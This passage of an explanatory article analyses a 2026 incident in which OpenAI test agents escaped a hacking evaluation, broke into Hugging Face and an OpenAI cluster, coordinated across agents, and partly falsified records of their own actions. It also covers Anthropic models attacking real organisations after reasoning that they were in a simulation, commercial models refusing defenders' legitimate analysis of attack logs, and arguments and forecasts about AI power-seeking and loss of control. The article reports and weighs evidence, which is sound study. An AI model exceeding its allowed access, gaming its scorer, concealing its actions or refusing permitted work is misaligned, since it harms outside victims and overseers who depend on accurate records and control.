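| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet. At about this time, an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access. |
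| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity disables the server. OpenAI takes it offline, revokes the agents' credentials and resumes hacking tests on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and get back onto the internet. |
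| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face with credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws that nobody had known about. |
| 13–19 July | Agents gain full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent of unknown origin has broken in. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it with the break-in and discloses its part. |
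| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account. |

The known damage was limited. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI later established that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

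Hugging Face's defenders wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data because the safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The defenders used a freely downloadable model instead.

### What the agents were after

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it described the agents as "hyperfocused" on solving their test, to the point of taking answers from Hugging Face's database. In August, it named four contributing patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents.

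The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating, but they continued because they had read that the scorer would also check how they obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

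Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale.

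Some agents called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and left the message board. One agent paused because it had classed an action as unauthorised, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

### What the outside investigation left out

The investigators had unusually good access, with six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often unreliable". OpenAI could redact their report and allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim extracts of agents' reasoning. They said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

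The scope is a bigger limitation. OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to cover 26 June to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier events in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. They therefore examined what the agents did much more closely than what OpenAI's staff decided. Evidence of the staff's mistakes comes mostly from OpenAI's own admissions. For example, staff investigated the alert of 27 June but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this decision, but its source was OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting such mistakes, but it also set the limits on what outsiders could investigate.

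### The UN panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose the incident for its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September. The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so it interprets the record rather than confirming it independently.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long expected to cause it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's brief, quotes Bengio as saying that all three had come together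 "in a real system, not a laboratory".

Each condition has different evidence. The evidence for a misaligned goal is that the agents tried to deceive the scorer, and their use of previously unknown flaws shows capability. OpenAI controlled the things that made the environment permissive, such as the shared server and the lack of monitoring.

By the panel's definition, the incident was a partial and temporary loss of control. OpenAI failed to keep the agents to their task, and its repairs in early July held for about a day after testing resumed. But the company could still shut down the test runs once it understood what was happening. The incident therefore did not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which people have no clear way to regain control.

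The panel's "immediate lesson" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It does not predict severe loss of control or give a probability or date for it, but it also refuses to treat that uncertainty as a sign that such systems will remain controllable.

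The press release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" goes further than the facts allow. OpenAI had not switched on several of its safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence that safeguards no longer work. In later tests, OpenAI's monitor of agents' written reasoning flagged the relevant activity and would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That result is somewhat favorable to OpenAI, because it tested the monitor it was using after the incident, not the one it had in July.

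### The case against the panel

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the panel's choice of case, its framing, its remedies and its lack of openness.

They ask why the panel began with this incident and why it presented the problem as one of agents. They think this treats familiar failures of secure design and oversight as something new. The panel had a good practical reason for its choice, since few AI failures have left such a detailed record. But a well-documented case need not be typical, and the panel, whose remit includes discrimination and child safety, gave one kind of risk a lot of publicity by starting there.

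Their main objection is to the framing. They argue that OpenAI's system did what the company built it to do, because it had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. In their view, writing that "agent activity" caused a server to fail shifts the blame from a company to its product. They also reject descriptions of agents as cheating, recognising a conflict or making a "sacrifice" for the group. An agent's written reasoning, they argue, cannot reveal an intention because it is only plausible text given its training and the situation.

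Others share parts of this view. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, saw no "rogue" agent and blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Free University of Brussels (VUB), criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's talk of successive "AI civilisations". The university's news service adds that OpenAI encouraged such language.

Tucker and colleagues want corporate liability to be the main remedy, because misconduct is already sufficient grounds for action without first settling the argument about catastrophe. The panel discussed liability but emphasised the difficulty of proving causation, defining reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one company to pay.

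The complaint about openness came soon after Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are a reason to examine the panel's choices closely, but it is not obvious how they would influence those choices. The brief is not good publicity for OpenAI, though a company might well prefer a debate about alignment to one about liability. The ties do not change the facts of the incident, which readers can check in the companies' and METR's reports.

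### Testing both readings

Most of the important facts fit both accounts.

| Fact | Bearing on company responsibility | Bearing on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff saw warning signs from late May, but testing continued | Strong support: earlier action could have prevented the break-in | Little either way |
| Most of the tasks that agents discussed were ones that OpenAI's models had never solved | OpenAI gave agents tasks that may have had no honest solution | Agents attacked outsiders when they could have reported failure |
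| Cheating increased during training, and training then reinforced it | OpenAI's methods rewarded the behaviour | The model carried the habit into later tests |
| The instructions and controls used in ChatGPT can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold | OpenAI had effective protection and did not use it | The tendency was still in the model when the protection was absent |
| Some agents refused to take part | The set-up did not make the attack inevitable | Some limits held, but not in most of the agents on the board |

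The claim that the system did what OpenAI built it to do is true in the sense that training rewarded success. But OpenAI wanted agents to break into the software they had been given, not into its own server or another company. If "what it was built to do" covers everything that training produces, no behaviour could count as a fault, and Newport's version has the same weakness.

The warning about describing the agents in human terms is stronger, but it affects only some of the panel's claims. Server records show what the agents did, whatever one thinks about their minds. The claim that they "knowingly" broke rules depends on their written reasoning, which is less reliable evidence. The panel said it used words like "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour. But Tucker and colleagues are right that it did not keep to this when it wrote that agents "willingly" took a risk for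 the group.

The two readings are compatible, because misalignment describes how the model behaved and company responsibility concerns who created the conditions and who should answer for the result. Saxe, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, called the incident an "inflection point in AI safety" and also thought better planning could have limited it.

Disagreement remains about the future. If poor security practice is enough to explain the incident, proper isolation, monitoring and liability should prevent another one. If training tends to produce agents that look for ways around restrictions, those measures may work now but fail against more capable models. The incident gives some support to both expectations. Known precautions would probably have caught these agents, but OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents still got out through flaws nobody had known about.

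### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that in six runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models did not have to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the test machines with live internet access. The instructions told the models that they had no access.

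The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* looked for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop. It reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
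- *An unreleased research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic drew "cautious optimism" from the newest model's better behaviour but acknowledged that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and contrasted them with OpenAI's case.

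A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described a failure of operational security, but also identified two alignment problems. One was "motivated reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep a convenient belief. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The update also covered the UK AI Security Institute's incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so neither an escape nor a faulty setting can explain those actions.

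Anthropic also trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed or rewarded cheating, then put it into simulations based partly on the OpenAI incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This supports the panel's claim that training can produce such behaviour. It also supports the panel's critics, because companies decide which tasks to train on and how carefully to check them. In April, Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of the training tasks it was using.

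### OpenAI's list of cases

On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment, along with six more cases from the previous six months. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* calls them "unexpected or concerning model behavior", while Kobie (2026) uses the blunter word "rogue" in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

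The best known is a breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was a human failure however one explains the agent's behaviour, and the case for company responsibility is hardest to rebut on this point.

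OpenAI chose which incidents to include in the list. Agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May, but the company decided not to publish the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outside researchers revealed it. Fortune (2026) reported that they then identified more websites where agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had acted without permission. The true number of incidents could therefore be well above 19.

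Some of the 19 cases from May and June may have a common origin, because agents in OpenAI's training runs were sharing ways to get onto the internet in those months. That would make the list weaker evidence of a general tendency in AI agents, and stronger evidence that one flaw at one company can spread widely before anybody notices.

### How often, and how far

The case shows that AI agents can leave a test, attack outsiders and tamper with the record without a person telling them to. It is not enough to estimate how often this happens, which would also require a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong.

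Anthropic's review comes closest to such a count, with six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But these were hacking tests with reduced safeguards, four of the six involved the same confusion over a company's name, and ordinary users rarely ask an agent to break into anything. The figure might be far too high for everyday work, and it isn't evidence about other developers' models. A rate per agent makes even less sense for OpenAI's case. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were influencing one another, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700.

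Collections of cases have the same limitation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. This reflects which company publishes such details more than whose agents misbehave most.

It is even harder to infer how far such an incident could go. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours believes that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and writes in *'Warning shots' for AI* that events are now bearing out arguments that were once theoretical. In a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

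The incident supports the early steps of those arguments but not the later ones. Agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them, acquired access they did not need for their assigned task and tried to hide evidence. But they were trying to get a passing score on a test, obstructed each other's work and spent days on a scoring rule that did not exist. They also depended on computers that OpenAI could turn off. The case for a lasting loss of control further assumes that future agents will be much more capable, that they will have aims which make them resist being stopped, and that safeguards will not keep up.

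## Arguments and forecasts about human extinction

Nobody can observe or test human extinction in advance, so people who warn that AI could cause it rely on an argument about how it could happen and on estimates of how likely it is. The argument is easier to examine because a reader can accept some steps and reject others, whereas an estimate is often just a number.

### The argument in four premises

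There are many versions of the argument, but most depend on four premises:

1. AI systems come to exceed people in the abilities that matter for gaining and keeping power, such as planning, science and hacking.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intend.
3. Power and survival are useful for many different goals, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to seek both.
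4. People fail to stop it.

If all four hold, people could permanently lose control, and might die out because they were in the way. The argument does not require the system to be conscious or malicious.

### Will AI exceed people?

Recent progress has strengthened the first premise the most, and even many sceptics accept a version of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group chosen because they doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe still gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. AI could also speed up its own improvement by doing AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named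 automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, objected that intelligence takes many forms, which a set of test scores cannot capture, and that the AI of the time was easily fooled and sometimes failed at basic logic. The second point is much weaker now that AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The essay's observation that robots improve more slowly than software is more useful to sceptics, because software without capable robots still needs people to act for it in the physical world.

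*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that comparing AI with unaided people is a mistake, because people's power over the world comes mainly from tools and institutions, and they will have AI tools too. An AI system would therefore have to outdo organised people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it could do much better than them at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. This objection is strong as long as people add something to what AI can do alone, but in the hacking tests of April 2026 the human operators added almost nothing.

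### Will it have the wrong goals?

Philosophers support the second premise with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is right, making a system more intelligent will not automatically make it kinder. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so the argument also needs a reason to expect bad goals in practice.

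The usual reason is that developers reward behaviour they can measure, which may differ from what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises this as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had been rewarded in training for the wrong behaviour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 54% of AI researchers asked about Russell's concern in 2023 called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on at the time.

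An AI with the wrong goal would not necessarily be deadly. Most software faults are only annoying, and companies have commercial reasons to fix an assistant that ignores its instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody would put a system in charge of something important until it had worked reliably in less important jobs, so an AI that took orders far too literally would fail long before it could do much damage. Their argument is stronger for clumsy systems than for one that behaves properly only while it is being watched. Models can already often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a minor job is weaker evidence of reliability than it used to be.

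### Would it seek power?

The third premise is called "instrumental convergence". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains it with two thought experiments. In the first, by Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible eliminates people because they might switch it off, or because their bodies contain useful material. In the second, which a standard textbook attributes to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a system told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

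AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 without trying to take over the planet's resources. Proponents of the argument would not be surprised, because it concerns a much more powerful system with no limits on what it may do to reach its goal. But the example shows how much the argument depends on those conditions. A system that wants to finish one task by Friday has little use for the planet, because gaining power may not be worth the effort even if it would help. A system that gives some weight to obeying people could let them turn it off.

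Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median respondent rated only one, "take actions to attain power", as less likely than not. These answers are opinion rather than evidence, but they show that many researchers who accept other parts of the argument are less sure about power-seeking.

Another reason to doubt extinction, according to Richards and colleagues, is that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligent system would therefore presumably preserve people, much as people need to preserve the plants that produce oxygen. They accept that this reason would no longer hold if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. Even before then, the system would only need to keep people alive and working, and could still deny them any say in the future.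 The argument is therefore stronger against extinction than against permanent loss of control.

### Would people fail to stop it?

Richards and colleagues object mainly to the fourth premise. They write that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and that AI cannot yet do any of these on its own. It would first need automated supply chains, control of weapons or a vast expansion of its infrastructure. Each would take years and require human decisions, so it would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and step in.

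Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly into dangerous uses, because organisations need time to adapt and regulators often limit such uses. They also think developers and users can control a system partly by restricting its access, monitoring it, and defending the things it might attack, so control does not depend entirely on giving it the right goals.

The strongest reply is that people may see a checkpoint and pass it anyway. A company that delays automation may lose business to one that does not, and a government may fear that a rival will get autonomous weapons first. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff let testing continue despite warning signs, although they could still stop the agents in the end. An AI system could also persuade or pay people to do physical work for it. Richards and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend teaching people to recognise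 manipulation, as companies do with fraudulent emails. That would help against ordinary deception but would be a weak defence against a system assumed to be far better at deception than any fraudster.

Killing everyone is also much harder than defeating a government, because some people live on remote islands and others would have time to hide. The fourth premise is therefore considerably more plausible for permanent loss of control than for literal extinction.

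Reasonable people reach such different totals partly because the probabilities of the four premises are multiplied together. Suppose each premise has the same chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. At 80% each, the chance that all four hold is about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50% it is about 6%, and at 20% it is 0.16%. Someone who is fairly doubtful of each premise can therefore reach a total more than 250 times lower than someone who is fairly confident. The calculation leaves out any catastrophe that could happen without all four premises being true.

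### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh describes such a path, an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The four-premise argument, by contrast, usually ends in what Kasirzadeh calls a *decisive* catastrophe, an abrupt event that destroys humanity or ruins its prospects.

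To show how this could happen, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made it nearly impossible to agree on facts. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and too few new ones have appeared. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government that few people trust will struggle to organise a response to an epidemic, and unemployed people may be easier to recruit for political violence.

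Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. An initial fault spreads through the connections, feedback makes it larger, and past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. Electricity networks can fail this way when one power station fails and overloads the next. Kasirzadeh describes the economy, politics and the military as connected in a similar way.

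Kasirzadeh's argument undermines the division between near-term and long-term risks because it makes near-term harms possible causes of existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton has said that his concerns differ from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, manipulation, surveillance and discrimination could be existentially serious when they occur together. No system would have to be superintelligent or have goals of its own, so the second and third premises would not be needed.

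The accumulative argument instead assumes that damage builds up faster than people repair it and that the final collapse is permanent. Permanence is harder to support, because societies have recovered from wars, plagues and depressions, often within decades. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which many small emissions add up. But scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air, while nobody has a comparable measure of how much lost trust a democracy can survive, and Kasirzadeh leaves the question of thresholds to other work. The story of 2040 shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable, but not that one is likely.

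### What AI researchers say

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They randomly assigned each person one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause this, with no time limit, and its median answer was 5%. The second group's question added "within the next 100 years", and its median was also 5%. The third group considered only cases caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median was 10%.

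That last result cannot be right if the three groups held similar views. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps the wording about losing control brought a vivid story to mind. Since a change of wording can produce the difference between 5% and 10%, that difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

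Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. On the first question the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. On a separate question, 68% thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

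Newspapers shortened the result to a 5% chance that AI could "wipe out humanity", in the words of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That leaves out "disempowerment", which many respondents may have had in mind. Katja Grace, defending the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

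### Why eight weeks of discussion changed little

The Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement more closely in 2022, when it brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the rest were specialists in various dangers. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

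In the follow-up study of April and May 2023, 11 concerned people and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the world economy tiny, for a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

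Ignorance of the other side's case does not seem to explain this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute traced the gap to four expectations:

- how soon AI will far surpass people in everything relevant;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI;
- how well society will respond.

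These correspond closely to the four premises, with the difficulty of killing everyone as a separate item.

The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The two groups differed most over speed. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

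Two general views of the world lay behind this disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants began from the fact that the spread of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent animals. Richards and colleagues reject that comparison, because less intelligent species have also wiped out more intelligent ones. For example, plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period by changing the atmosphere. This shows that intelligence does not decide which species survive, but it isn't very reassuring, because it also shows that a species can help to cause extinctions without any intention to do so.

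The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning whether this happened would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their views more than theory would, and the incidents of 2026 provide some. Asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

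### The newest group estimates

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge near-term and long-term risks on one scale, looking ahead five years. They used the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT database and a Delphi process, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

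The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, followed by 18.0% for concentrated power. The experts put false information, which most people would call a near-term risk, at 12.8%. With practical and affordable precautions, the figure for misaligned AI fell by eight points to 9%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

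These numbers sound far more alarming than the earlier ones because the study used a much lower threshold for "catastrophe". More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would qualify, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. They also warn against combining the 18 figures into a probability of at least one catastrophe, because many of the events would be connected. The study is more useful for comparing risks. On average, its experts did not consider concentrated power and extreme AI capabilities to be vastly different in seriousness.

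*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the first AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among people. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the answers are not independent. The models were trained on much of the same text, which probably included the surveys of human experts.

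| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | No limit | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
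| 11 concerned participants, 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | By 2100 | 20% |
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% |

### Individual estimates

Estimates by well-known individuals attract more attention than surveys, although each is only one person's opinion. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had warned of human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Hubinger judged current models low-risk.

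The same paper gives estimates by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates by Bengio and Amodei, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the most extreme estimates.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom", variously defined | Not given |
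| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | Not given |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not given |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction | Not given |
| Marcus Williams (reported) | 70% | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | "Doom", variously defined | Not given |

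Averaging the estimates in this table makes no sense because they are estimates of different things. Williams's 70% applies only if nobody acts, and he may think it quite likely that somebody will. Amodei's figure covers disasters that most of humanity would survive. But different definitions don't explain the whole gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, who also disagree about the risk itself.

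### How far to trust the numbers

Survey results depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a question much like the one AI Impacts had used. The median answer was already in the 40% to 60% range before the event began. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

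The AI Impacts survey is less exposed to this problem, though only 15% of the researchers it contacted took part. The invitation did not mention risk, most participants were paid, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce that figure. But all the respondents had chosen careers in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such people may be too optimistic about how far the field will get, which could raise or lower their estimates of the danger.

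Small changes in a question can change the answers enormously. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's experiments, college graduates gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after they had seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed. She argues that someone who means one in a million might write 0% or 1%, but would be unlikely to write 5%. This is a fair defence of the median, but it does not show which way of asking produces more accurate answers. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a recent round of questions about AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, which is at least a clearer event than "disempowerment".

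Nobody can build a track record of forecasting human extinction. A weather forecaster who says "10%" on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. The nearest substitute is to test the same people on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, so their overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's extinction estimate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That counts somewhat against the lowest extinction estimates, at least where these depended on slow progress.

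AI researchers have made similar mistakes. Respondents to a 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. Misjudging how fast AI will advance does not make researchers wrong about its dangers, because someone can expect superhuman AI next year and still think it will be harmless.

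### When people expect advanced AI

Forecast dates for advanced AI have generally become earlier. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040 to 2050. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the forecast was a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027.

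Here too, the wording of the question affects forecasts a great deal. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the forecast date moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Respondents asked to name the year with a 50% chance of machine superiority at tasks put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability by a particular year implied 34 years.

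More recent forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had expected in the summer of 2025. On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a bigger change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

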